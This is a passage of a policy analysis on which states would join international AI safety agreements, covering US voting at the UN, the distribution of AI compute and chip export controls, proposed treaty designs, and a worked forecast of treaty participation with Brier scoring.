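American democracy weakened over this period, with a record fall for the country on V-Dem's liberal democracy index in 2025, but the timing doesn't fit an explanation based on regime type. The United States turned down the Paris statement three weeks after the new president took office, when its latest annual score was still the one for 2024. It endorsed the New Delhi declaration a year later, after the fall. The idea that a less democratic United States had become more comfortable with India as a host is also unconvincing, because India had co-chaired the Paris summit too.

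The change in American behavior is also larger than regime type would predict. Even if the American electoral democracy score fell by 0.18, as much as the liberal democracy score, Fairley and colleagues' cautious estimate would imply only about two fewer memberships out of the dozens a typical state holds. That estimate gives no reason to expect a country to go from sponsoring UN resolutions on AI to opposing almost every one that came to a vote.

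A change of government explains both the timing and the abruptness. The same administration lowered the democracy score and changed the policy on AI, so researchers who run a regression on annual American data could find that the two moved together and wrongly conclude that one caused the other.

The reasoning would also be circular if the only evidence that the administration disliked UN oversight of AI were its votes against that oversight. Votes on other subjects provide a separate check. Erik Voeten, who helped develop the ideal points, compares how countries vote on the same resolutions from one year to the next in Good Authority's *The world isn't moving away from the U.S* (2026). The United States switched its position on 12 of them in 2025, more than in any earlier year, and many concerned arms control, development aid or human rights. It had switched on four in 2018 and three in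 2019, during Trump's first term, and the Biden administration reversed five of those seven in 2021. In 2025, 104 countries, including the main American allies, switched on none.

Argentina, which remained a democracy under Javier Milei, was the other country that stood out for switching in 2025. It also voted against the resolution on AI in nuclear command, abstained on the resolution on military AI and did not join the New Delhi declaration.

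The administration has endorsed a text about spreading the benefits of AI and signed one about protecting supply chains, but it has opposed bodies that might acquire authority over the technology. When it voted against appointing the members of the UN's AI panel, joined only by Paraguay, it called the panel "a significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence", according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members* (2026). The content of a text and who would be in charge predict these choices much better than the regime type of the sponsor or of the United States.

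## Placing non-democratic states that invest heavily in compute

A safety agreement would achieve little without the states able to build dangerous systems, and some of those are autocracies. China already trains advanced models. The United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia are spending heavily on data centres, mostly with American chips. V-Dem classes all three as closed autocracies, yet they have joined different arrangements, so regime type can't explain the differences between them.

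Chip supply might predict which compute-rich autocracies join international AI safety agreements. One hypothesis is that an autocracy that depends on American chips follows the United States, while a self-reliant one builds its own forum.

### Where compute is, who owns it and who uses it

Researchers usually measure compute in H100-equivalents, a chip's peak speed divided by that of Nvidia's H100. *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, an article in ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology, uses this unit. Researchers can assign chips to the country where the chips sit, the country where their owner is based, or the country whose companies use them, and the highest resulting total for China is more than twice the lowest.

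| What one counts | China's share of world AI compute |
|---|---|
| Chips located in China | About 10% |
| Chips owned by Chinese companies, excluding smuggled ones | Just over 5% |
| Chips owned by Chinese companies, including smuggled ones | About 8% |
| Chips used by Chinese companies, including rented ones abroad | About 12–13% |

The location figure comes from Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, which summarizes a research group's estimates from customs records and Chinese production data. It covers chips acquired since 2022, 72 percent of which went to the United States. The lower ownership figure is for the end of 2025 and comes from Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026). Google then owned about 5 million H100-equivalents, a quarter of the world's total, which implies a total of around 20 million. Adding Epoch AI's median estimate of 660,000 smuggled H100-equivalents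 brings China's share to about 8 percent, although the number smuggled could be from 290,000 to 1.6 million.

The figure for use assumes that Chinese companies rent a fifth of their available compute abroad, as ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* estimates. The Brazilian news report *Como empresas de IA da China contornam sanções para obter chips* (iG, 2026) says that the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, expected this share to be 24 percent by the end of 2026, with three-quarters of the rented compute in Southeast Asia.

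Much of the rented compute is in Malaysia, which V-Dem classes as a democracy. By ChinaTalk's count, three data centres in the state of Johor hold about 94 percent of the overseas compute that Epoch AI tracks at sites with likely Chinese tenants. A table of compute by location would count those chips under a democracy, even though most of their users are probably Chinese.

None of these measures shows what a government controls. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* (2026) cautions that its Chinese total refers to companies based in China, not the Chinese state. Liu and Turobov (2026), in *AI supply chain country report*, likewise write that hosting a supply chain activity or being home to the company behind it does not establish government control.

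### China

China is far behind the United States in compute and less self-reliant than the hypothesis requires. *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (何, 2026), a Taiwanese report on Epoch AI's figures, says that China has about 18 percent of the world's AI chips but only about 10 percent of the computing power, because it relies more on weaker chips. The gap is widening, since the United States took 78 percent of new compute in the first half of 2026. *US dominates world's largest AI data centers* (Liang, 2026) reports that only three of the 60 largest AI data centres are in China.

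Huawei has overtaken Nvidia on paper as China's main source of AI computing power, after the United States tightened controls on a chip Nvidia had been selling there. But Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce less than 4 percent as much compute as Nvidia in 2026, and perhaps 1 percent by 2028 if it can't get foreign memory chips. Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has about 7 percent of the capacity of the world's largest, in Tennessee.

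Chinese companies use American chips to make up some of the difference. Epoch AI's median estimate is that smuggled American chips provided roughly a third of China's compute at the end of 2025. ChinaTalk also cites an analysis by Will DePue, formerly of OpenAI, suggesting that six leading models from four Chinese laboratories show signs of Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips, which those laboratories can only rent or smuggle.

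China supported the Bletchley Declaration and endorsed the New Delhi text, but did not back the Seoul ministers' statement or the A Coruña text on military AI. It also founded WAICO, making it the only compute-rich autocracy to have built its own forum. Having little chip supply to lose may explain this better than self-reliance does, since China still depends partly on American chips. The United States restricts China's access because it is a rival, and would probably do so whether or not WAICO existed.

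### The United Arab Emirates

Published figures for the UAE often count unfinished buildings together with chips in use. Stargate UAE is a planned one-gigawatt cluster inside a five-gigawatt campus in Abu Dhabi. The Emirati company G42 is building it, OpenAI and Oracle are to operate it, and Nvidia supplies the chips, according to Khaleej Times' *How UAE is building AI power through infrastructure, talent* (2026). In late October, the newspaper expected the first 200 megawatts to come online before the end of 2026.

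At very roughly one kilowatt per H100-equivalent, 200 megawatts would support about 200,000 H100-equivalents, or 1 percent of the world total at the end of 2025. The full campus would support about 5 million, or 25 percent of that total. The 25 percent figure overstates the campus's eventual share, because other countries will also have built a great deal by the time it is complete.

TRG Datacenters' *The World’s Top AI Superpowers in 2025*, a ranking by a data centre company, credits the UAE with 23.1 million H100-equivalents and China with 400,000. The UAE figure exceeds the world total implied by Epoch AI's estimates, so it can't be operating capacity.

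The UAE supported the Bletchley and New Delhi declarations and signed the San Francisco Declaration, the US-led text on supply chains. It is not among WAICO's 37 named signatories.

### Saudi Arabia

Saudi Arabia has announced data centre projects of 1.5, 1 and 1 gigawatts, according to Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast*. Together they would be smaller than the Emirati campus, and all three figures are for announced capacity rather than chips in operation. A firmer figure comes from a licence that the US Commerce Department announced in November 2025, which allowed Humain, a state-backed Saudi company, to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips if it met security and reporting requirements. G42 received the same allowance. Each batch is probably less than 1 percent of world compute.

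Saudi Arabia is harder to place in either camp. It supported the Bletchley Declaration, the Seoul ministers' statement and the New Delhi text, and in 2026 it joined GPAI, whose members commit to democratic values. But it has not signed the San Francisco Declaration, and it is not among the named signatories of the WAICO agreement.

### Qatar and Russia

Epoch AI's headline figures put about 18 percent of world compute outside the United States and China, a share that includes Qatar and Russia. Qatar signed the San Francisco Declaration but neither the Bletchley nor the New Delhi text. Russia endorsed New Delhi and has accepted the WAICO agreement.

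Russia is a useful comparison because it lacks secure access to American chips and, unlike China, has no large chip industry of its own. It joined China's forum instead of founding one. This fits the idea that states join rival bodies when they have little access to American chips to lose, but Russia's wider conflict with the United States would explain the choice just as well.

### How chip supply gives the United States leverage

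The United States brought the UAE and Saudi Arabia under its chip controls in 2023, as the researcher Lennart Heim recounts in ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY EDITION*. Exporters need a licence, which the American government can refuse, delay or make conditional. Data centres need new chips every few years, so buyers have a reason to keep meeting the conditions after the first delivery.

The conditions can include security assurances about who may enter a site, who may use the chips and how the operator will prevent theft. They can also limit dealings with China. When Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in G42 in 2024, the companies gave the US and UAE governments binding security assurances, and G42 agreed to remove Chinese equipment from its systems.

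Under a US rule that took effect on 19 November 2026, suppliers need a licence to send advanced chips to any foreign data centre that gives Chinese companies access to more than the equivalent of about 760 H100s. The rule counts any firm with a Chinese parent as Chinese, and treats a data centre as a possible violator if its operator won't answer questions about its customers. Existing providers have 90 days to get licences. An Emirati operator could therefore put its own chip supply at risk by renting a large cluster to a Chinese laboratory.

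The rule may be weaker in practice because Chinese companies can still use foreign chips for commercial recommender systems, which choose what users see, and ChinaTalk doubts that the Commerce Department will enforce it fully. ChinaTalk estimates that for each additional tenth of China's rented compute the rule stops, the country's most advanced computing capacity would be set back by a little over a month by the end of 2028.

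The Gulf states have some leverage too, because American companies want to build quickly. In a model from the Carnegie Endowment (2026), a one-year delay costs a 100-megawatt American data centre more than $500 million over its lifetime, and the United States and the UAE rank as the most competitive places to build. War could reduce that advantage. Epoch AI warned in April 2026 that a long crisis in the Strait of Hormuz might slow data centre construction and disrupt Gulf investment in AI.

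Democracies can be dependent too. In June 2026 the Commerce Department told Anthropic, an American AI developer, to get licences before giving any foreign person access to its two most advanced models. Anthropic couldn't quickly separate foreign users from American ones, so it switched the models off for everyone, and governments and businesses in allied countries lost access without warning. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) concludes that a producing state can withdraw access within days, even from its allies.

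### Do dependent autocracies follow their supplier?

Joining the San Francisco Declaration or WAICO can show whether a state was following the United States or China, because each includes only one of the two. Both countries joined the Bletchley and New Delhi texts, so a state's decision to join those doesn't show which one it was following.

| State | Access to American AI chips | San Francisco Declaration | WAICO |
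|---|---|---|---|
| China | Restricted | No | Founder |
| Russia | Under export controls | No | Yes |
| UAE | Under licence | Yes | No |
| Qatar | Partner in US supply-chain initiative | Yes | No |
| Saudi Arabia | Under licence | No | No |

No state in the table that gets chips with American approval has joined WAICO, and neither of the two under tighter restrictions has signed the San Francisco text. Saudi Arabia only partly fits the hypothesis, since it has stayed out of WAICO but has not joined the American forum either.

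Oman is the only one of the six Gulf monarchies among WAICO's 37 named signatories. Europe 2031 does not list Oman, Bahrain or Kuwait among the countries with gigawatt-scale projects. The other three monarchies have large projects or a place in the American initiative, and none of them has joined, so the two groups differ by one signatory.

Apart from China, Russia, India, Singapore and the three Gulf states in the table, V-Dem classifies 80 UN members as autocracies, most of which have little compute. Twenty-seven of the 80 (34 percent) signed the WAICO agreement, while none of the three Gulf states did.

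That gap could easily be luck. If a lottery had given WAICO's 29 autocratic places to the 87 autocracies in the UN, the chance of all three Gulf states missing out would be

(58 × 57 × 56) / (87 × 86 × 85) ≈ 29%.

Wealth is another possible explanation. WAICO mainly offers developing countries help with AI capacity, and a government that can buy its own data centres has less use for that help. Brunei, a rich absolute monarchy, did sign, so wealth doesn't rule out joining, but this one case shows little else.

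There are also clear exceptions to the hypothesis. Indonesia hosts an Oracle data centre and still signed the WAICO agreement. So did Malaysia, which iG reports has attracted billions of dollars from Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle. The November rule also requires licences for shipments of advanced AI chips to five countries, to stop buyers passing them on to China. It exempts buyers with headquarters in the United States if the exporter reports the shipments every month. Three of the five countries (Brazil, Indonesia and Malaysia) had signed the WAICO agreement in July. Buying American chips evidently doesn't keep a state out of a Chinese forum, although a state with a large project that needs American approval may be more cautious.

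The Gulf states do not follow the United States on everything. None of them joined it in voting against the appointment of the UN's AI panel or against the 2025 resolution on military AI. Chip supply probably influences them most on questions of who gets chips, and much less on what the UN should discuss.

The six Gulf states have very different ambitions for data centres, but they responded the same way to earlier international AI texts. Albous, Al-Jayyousi and Stephens (2025), in *AI Governance in the GCC States*, found that by January 2025 all six had taken part in UNESCO's recommendation on AI ethics and the UN General Assembly's 2024 text on AI. None had adhered to the OECD principles or signed the European convention.

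Such a small number of cases can make the hypothesis more or less plausible but can't settle it. A change over time would be better evidence than another count of cases. If Saudi Arabia joined WAICO soon after losing its chip licences, or Oman withdrew shortly before receiving some, it would be much harder to attribute the decision to wealth or region.

### How much compute three coalitions would cover

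The safest way to estimate a coalition's share of compute is to set limits on it. The United States has 72 percent of the compute acquired since 2022 and China has about 10 percent, leaving about 18 percent for all other countries. A Hindi-language explainer on chips and electricity from the Indian news outlet ABP Live puts India at 1.6 percent. For the Gulf states, 1 percent is a reasonable working figure, since the first phase of Stargate UAE would have added about that much to the total at the end of 2025.

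The lower limits below assume that no democracy except the United States has any compute. The upper limits assume that all the compute outside the United States, China, India and the Gulf is in democracies.

| Coalition | Lower limit | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|
| Democracies only | 72% | 87% |
| Democracies and the Gulf states | 73% | 88% |
| Democracies, the Gulf states and China | 83% | 98% |

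The true figures are probably nearer the upper limits, because Europe, Japan, South Korea and Canada have substantial data centres. Counting India as a democracy, as the EIU does, would add 1.6 points to the upper limits.

Adding China increases coverage about ten times as much as adding the Gulf. The Gulf's share may grow. Europe 2031 assumes that countries outside the United States, China and Europe will have about 11 percent of world compute by the end of the decade. It lists announced projects totaling nearly 24 gigawatts in those countries, including 8.5 gigawatts in the UAE and Saudi Arabia. If all the projects proceed at the same rate, these two countries would have about 4 percent of world compute.

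Counting compute by owner rather than by location changes the result for China. The five largest American cloud and data centre companies owned just over 70 percent of world compute at the end of 2025, so a coalition of democracies would still start with about the same share as in a count by location. Adding China would raise that share by only about 5 percentage points, or 8 if smuggled chips are counted. Ownership is the better measure if an agreement regulates companies through their home governments, while location matters more if it relies on inspectors visiting data centres.

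On either measure, the United States has most of the compute in a coalition of democracies. The other democracies have at most about 15 percent of the compute by location, so the United States is at least as pivotal as China.

### Should democracies go first?

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued for a coalition of democracies in a June 2026 essay, *Policy on the AI Exponential*. Jordan Ryan summarized and criticized the essay that month in *The Limits of a Coalition of Democracies*, which describes the proposal as having a domestic half and an international half.

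At home, independent assessors would test models above a compute threshold for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that speeds up the other three. Governments could block or reverse the release of a model that failed. Abroad, democracies would coordinate their rules, share chips and chipmaking technology with trusted partners, and restrict adversaries' access. Universal participation would be a longer-term aim.

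The compute figures support much of this. A group with more than 70 percent of the world's compute could set testing rules for many of the most powerful systems without waiting for a global treaty, and control over chips would give outsiders a reason to accept the rules later. *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026) also calls for democracies to build AI infrastructure together, and argues that they have only a narrow window to pull ahead. But the UAE's high ranking comes from the same paper and shows the drawback of a strictly democratic coalition. Companies that want to build quickly have good reason to choose an autocracy, so the coalition would give up useful sites.

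Ryan thinks the proposal fails on the international side for three reasons. A biological weapon or an out-of-control AI system would threaten coalition members and non-members alike. Verification has to reach the places where the risks are, not only those that members already trust. And rules lack legitimacy if the states expected to obey them had no part in writing them. He also objects that the essay treats developing countries only as recipients of benefits, although many have weak health systems and cyber defences and so are among the most exposed.

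China has 10 percent of world compute, which supports his first reason because danger doesn't rise in proportion to a country's share. In July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3, a model whose weights anyone can download. Woodward and Rogoyski report that British and American government testers gave it a simulated corporate network to break into, a task that would take a human expert about 20 hours. Kimi K3 succeeded once in ten attempts, while the strongest closed models succeeded six or seven times. A coalition that tested every model its members made could still face capable models from outside.

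Ryan's case is weaker on how broad verification would work. He points to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and the International Atomic Energy Agency, which included rivals, but nuclear inspectors look for physical material. He concedes that biological weapons are a harder precedent. In 2001 the United States rejected a draft inspection system for them after a decade of negotiation. He takes this as a reason to start designing AI verification early, but it could equally be a reason to expect failure and to want democracies to have their own rules in the meantime.

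He proposes a UN General Assembly process on verification before the next major leap in capability, and eventually a body that could certify or restrict the most dangerous systems. Amodei's coalition need not rule that out. The two plans conflict mainly over chips, because a state has little reason to open its data centres to inspectors from a coalition that is trying to hold it back.

China's government rejects such groups as ideological and exclusive. VOA reports that after the San Francisco signing, Mao Ning, a foreign ministry spokesperson, said AI should benefit all humanity. The charge of exclusivity fits both Amodei's plan and the San Francisco Declaration, but the charge of ideology fits the plan better, since four of the declaration's ten signatories are autocracies. China has an interest in making this argument because it is the main country both would exclude, but that doesn't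 make the argument wrong.

### What Washington and Beijing discussed in 2026

The US and Chinese governments have talked directly about AI risks. *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI’s Deadliest Risks* (2026), a commentary from the Geneva security centre GCSP, reports that US Treasury secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC in May 2026 that the two governments would set up a protocol to keep the most advanced models away from terrorists and other rogue actors. The commentary argues that governments with very different political systems now worry about the same few dangers. Its examples include pre-release testing rules from the Shanghai AI Laboratory and a framework from G42 that increases scrutiny as models become more capable.

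In November, Bessent said American and Chinese officials would use the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen to work out how to warn each other about AI safety problems and share methods of testing advanced systems. Sources told Reuters that other planned talks would cover misuse. The planned emergency channel was still not working, so the two governments communicated mostly through direct contact between senior officials.

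Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen on 19 November, the day the American rule on rented chips took effect, and then held a three-way meeting with Vladimir Putin. *Trump, Xi and Putin end historic summit* (2026), an Associated Press account in The Straits Times, reports calls for peace and fewer nuclear weapons but no agreement on AI, including on warnings or testing. Analysts quoted in it expected little change in the countries' disputes over the technology. Officials may have made progress privately, but a stated plan to discuss warnings does not yet count as participating in an agreement.

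The nuclear talks suggest why limits on AI would be harder to agree on than warnings. China has just over 600 warheads, while the United States and Russia have more than 5,000 each, so China has less reason to accept a cap. China also has only about a seventh as much compute located within its borders as the United States has. Freezing both countries at their current levels would preserve that gap, while an agreement to report accidents would still let China try to catch up.

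## Forecasting who would join a binding safety agreement

Governments have not yet negotiated a binding treaty to limit the development of dangerous AI, so a forecast of who would join one has to start from researchers' drafts and from treaties on other technologies. It can follow five steps:

1. Fix the text, the entry rule, the act that counts as joining, and the deadline.
2. List the eligible states.
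3. Take a starting rate from the most similar past agreement.
4. Adjust that rate for who receives an invitation, each state's ties to the sponsor, what compliance would cost, and how much compute the state stands to gain or lose.
5. Estimate the pivotal states separately, allowing for the effect of each one's decision on the others.

Forecasters should predict whether a state will be a member on a given date, because states sometimes leave. The United States withdrew from the nuclear deal with Iran two years after it took effect, and Russia suspended its participation in the New START arms treaty in 2023 (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, *Governing dual-use technologies*, 2024).

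The best starting rate for this forecast comes from a treaty with inspectors, such as the Chemical Weapons Convention. It has 193 members, nearly every state, so regime type can explain very little about who eventually joined. The Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectors, and a secret Soviet weapons programme went undetected under it. Joining it requires much less of a government, so its joining rate is a poor guide to how many states would join a treaty with inspections.

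### Three published designs

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a coalition led by the United States and China. It comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American research group that wants to halt the development of AI much smarter than humans until it can be made safe. The draft agreement would ban training runs of more than 10²⁴ floating-point operations (FLOP), the basic calculations of training. The Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 used about four times that. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would need approval from both American and Chinese inspectors. Members would also have to ban some AI research and keep any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, in a monitored facility. A member could leave with 12 months' notice,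 but would have to give up or disable its large clusters.

The pivotal states are the United States, China and the main chip suppliers: Taiwan, the Netherlands and South Korea. Because of its status, Taiwan would find it hard to sign alongside China, so Scher and colleagues suggest a side arrangement like the one under which Taiwan already accepts nuclear inspections.

Any state could join, but regime type might make joining harder. A democratic government might have to defend the research ban in court. A closed autocracy would have to protect whistleblowers and accept that other members could give them asylum. The United States and China would each have a veto, which should make it easier for both to join. But short-notice inspections would need both countries' consent, so either could block an inspection of its own sites.

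*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) proposes a less drastic treaty. Developers could train models above a compute threshold if they passed audits of the model, its security and their risk management. AI safety institutes would set the threshold, and members would have to pause any model whose risks the institutes judged unacceptable. Earlier proposals reviewed in the paper would start regulating at between 10²¹ and 10²⁵ FLOP, so a forecaster needs to know the threshold before estimating how much the treaty would burden each state.

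Scholefield and colleagues say the treaty would be effective only if both the United States and China joined. Regime type probably matters less here than whether a state has an agency that can test models and enforce a pause. Neither the United States nor China clearly has one. Building on the existing network of institutes would make entry easier for its mostly democratic members, but China might be reluctant to join a system that others designed.

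Belfield (2024) proposes combining four institutions in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, a paper posted in July 2025. Governments would regulate advanced AI at home, and an international agency would check their rules. Members of a chip agreement would export the most advanced chips only to states that passed those checks. The United States and allied liberal democracies would train the most advanced models together with private companies. The allies would share costs, which Belfield expects to reach hundreds of billions of dollars, while the United States would host the computers and probably make the final decisions.

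The pivotal states for the chip agreement are the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea. Regime type should help a state enter the joint project, but only because the project is for liberal democracies. These states are also American allies, so their joining would not show that similar institutions brought them together. Belfield expects the international agency to leave China out, at least at first, because of its rivalry with the United States, its objections to chip controls, and fears of espionage. He warns that the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia might resent limits on their chip imports. He rates the joint project as safer and more legitimate than a purely private or national one, but less feasible than either.

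### A worked forecast

If the United States and China open the text by Scher and colleagues for signature at the end of 2028, what is the chance that all five pivotal governments will be taking part at the end of 2033? Taiwan counts as taking part if it accepts the side arrangement. The probabilities below are illustrative, and readers should replace them with their own.

All 193 UN members are eligible to join, and four of them are pivotal. Suppose that 20 of the other 189 have substantial AI computing power and the remaining 169 have little.

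The chemical weapons treaty is a reasonable starting point, but its membership took decades to become nearly universal. In Vignoli and Onderco's data on UN treaties, states took about seven years on average to ratify. If a state's chance of ratifying is the same every year, the share that ratifies within five years is

1 − e^(−5/7) ≈ 51%.

Rounding this to 50 percent gives starting odds of 1. Each adjustment then multiplies the odds.

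| Factor | 169 states with little compute | 20 states with more |
|---|---|---|
| Starting odds | 1 | 1 |
| Invitation (open to all) | × 1 | × 1 |
| Ties to at least one of the two sponsors | × 2 | × 2 |
| Cost of compliance | × 1.5 | × 0.25 |
| Chips that outsiders would lose | × 1 | × 2 |
| Final odds | 3 | 1 |
| Chance of joining | 75% | 50% |

Regime type changes these figures only slightly. If we apply Vignoli and Onderco's 18 percent gap in yearly ratification, the 75 percent figure becomes about 78 percent for democracies and 74 percent for autocracies.

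Forecasts about the pivotal states require more specific evidence, and recent diplomacy between the United States and China is mixed. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, reported in September that a new "Super Intelligence Dialogue" would meet by November. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that the White House said the two leaders had agreed to use "super intelligence" as their term for AI in general, so the name is not a sign that either government wants to ban superintelligence.

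After the Shenzhen summit in November, Bessent said Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). Chinese state media reported that Xi told Trump the two countries should work together to keep AI under human control (quoted in Rediff, *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations*, 2026).

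But according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, no written statement from the talks includes the military agreement. Trump has also said that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of the technology. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance. A spoken promise that nobody can check is only weak evidence that either government would accept foreign inspectors in its data centres.

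In the example, the United States would have helped to open the treaty but has a 40 percent chance of being a member in 2033, because a new president takes office in January 2029 and ratification needs two-thirds of the Senate. The other four decisions depend heavily on the American one.

| Government | If the United States joins | If it does not | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | 80% | 10% | 38% |
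| Netherlands, South Korea and Taiwan (each) | 90% | 15% | 45% |

The chance that all five take part is

0.40 × 0.80 × 0.90 × 0.90 × 0.90 ≈ 23%.

About 138 UN members, or 72 percent, are expected to join. A treaty could therefore have high expected participation but less than a one-in-four chance of including every state it needs.

Someone who treated the five decisions as independent would multiply the overall chances instead:

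0.40 × 0.38 × 0.45 × 0.45 × 0.45 ≈ 1.4%.

That is about one-seventeenth of the better estimate, because it leaves out how often the allies would follow the United States. For other questions, assuming independence makes the estimate too high. For example, Belfield's chip agreement might work with only one indispensable supplier, such as the Netherlands, home to ASML, the only maker of the most advanced chipmaking machines. With the same numbers, the chance that at least one of the three suppliers joins would be 83 percent if they decided independently, but 63 percent if their decisions depend on the United States as in the table.

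All of this assumes that the two governments open the treaty. Scher and colleagues say the political will does not yet exist. If the treaty has a 5 percent chance of opening by the end of 2028, the chance of both steps happening is about 1 percent.

### Scoring the forecast

The Brier score measures how far a set of probabilities was from what happened:

B = (1/N) × Σ(p − o)².

N is the number of forecasts, p is the probability given to each event, and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A perfect score is 0, and a forecaster who always says 50 percent gets 0.25. The 23 percent forecast would score 0.05 if at least one pivotal government stayed out and 0.59 if all five joined. The 1.4 percent forecast would score almost 0 in the first case and 0.97 in the second. One outcome can't show which method is better, so forecasters need to compare scores over many agreements.

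Averaging forecast errors over all states can hide the ones that matter most. If a forecaster gave the United States a 90 percent chance of joining and it stayed out, the squared error of 0.81 would add only 0.81/193, or about 0.004, to the average for all UN members, so it is better to score the pivotal states separately.

Brier scores can also measure how much regime type improves a forecast. Of the 172 UN members that V-Dem classifies, 35 signed the WAICO agreement. A forecast that gave every state the average rate of 20 percent would have scored 0.162. One that gave democracies 7 percent and autocracies 33 percent, their actual rates, would have scored 0.145, about a tenth better. In the worked forecast, replacing a single rate with 78 and 74 percent would improve the expected score by only about 0.0004, even if both figures were exactly right.

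Forecasts that depend on the treaty opening for signature can't be scored if it never opens. Forecasters should therefore also answer questions with nearer deadlines, such as whether the United States and China will publish a written agreement on AI by the end of 2027.

### Could a treaty work without everyone?

MIRI argues that a coalition could stop dangerous AI development without universal membership if it controlled chips, the factories that make them, and access to cloud computing. American companies design most AI chips, Taiwan's TSMC manufactures nearly all of them, and Korean and American companies make most of the memory they need. The coalition could deny chips to outsiders, whose existing stock would gradually wear out or become obsolete. It would monitor its own data centres so that outsiders could not rent them for banned training. Members would get access to the coalition's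 computers for approved uses, and non-members would face bans on exporting their AI services.

The argument is convincing for most countries, which could not build a leading AI data centre without those suppliers. It is much less convincing for China, which has its own chip industry. MIRI's coalition includes China from the start. The argument therefore supports a coalition that leaves out many small states, but not one limited to democracies. In 2025 Scher and colleagues estimated that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months.

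Control over chips would also weaken if AI research continued outside the coalition. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of capability falls threefold each year. At that rate, it would fall by a factor of 243 in five years. A model that needs 10²⁴ FLOP today would then need about 4 × 10²¹, which is below the level at which their draft requires monitoring. Sixteen H100s, the largest cluster the draft leaves unmonitored, would take about four years to do the original run at half their peak speed. After five years of such progress, the same chips could train an equally capable model in about six days.

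That is why the draft restricts research as well as chips, and why MIRI worries about researchers moving to non-member states. MIRI expects that a state with few chips would need many years to cancel out the coalition's advantage. That seems plausible for a state working alone, but less so for one that could hire experienced researchers or use published methods. A partial coalition could probably gain several years, though the number would depend on how well it kept research from spreading.

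### How a treaty would work inside China

Many treaty proposals rely on national regulators that act independently of the government, but in China's one-party system, regulators answer to the Communist Party and are unlikely to stop a laboratory that the leadership wants to succeed. Local officials may also protect companies that bring growth and prestige to their region. During a campaign against air pollution that began in 2013, local governments in Hebei and Shandong under-reported emissions and disabled monitors. This changed only when the central government sent its own inspectors.

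A treaty with China is still possible, but these problems are a reason to rely on outside verification and technical competence instead of regulators' independence. China's civil nuclear industry is a useful precedent, because international inspectors work there alongside Chinese agencies that belong to Party-led ministries. The problems are most serious for the treaty proposed by Scholefield and colleagues, which depends on national institutes to demand a pause. The draft by Scher and colleagues relies more on foreign inspectors and intelligence agencies.

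China and the United States are the pivotal states. Weak domestic enforcement gives China's leaders less to lose by joining, but it makes the US Senate less likely to ratify. Leaving a treaty could mean losing access to foreign chips that China still needs, but that threat will weaken as its own chip industry improves. US commitments may not last either, since a new president may abandon them.

### Common errors

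Counting signatures can make a treaty look more successful than it is. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty has 191 parties, but India, Pakistan and Israel built nuclear weapons without joining, and North Korea withdrew and then tested one. More than 170 states have ratified the 1996 treaty banning nuclear tests, but it has not entered into force because all 44 states named in it must ratify, and several, including the United States and China, have not.

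Joining rates for loose declarations are a poor guide to joining rates for binding treaties. The Bletchley Declaration's perfect acceptance rate shows very little about how many countries would let inspectors into their data centres. Signature counts can also overstate how many countries have joined a treaty. Only two of WAICO's 38 signatories are known to have ratified or accepted the agreement.

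Forecasters also make a mistake when they treat a country's regime classification as fixed. If one country in 50 crossed the line between democracy and autocracy each year, about 15 percent would cross it at least once between 2025 and 2033. A forecast for 2033 should therefore allow for changes in regime type. It should also allow for policy changes under the same type of regime, as when the United States, a democracy throughout, agreed to the Iran nuclear deal and later withdrew.
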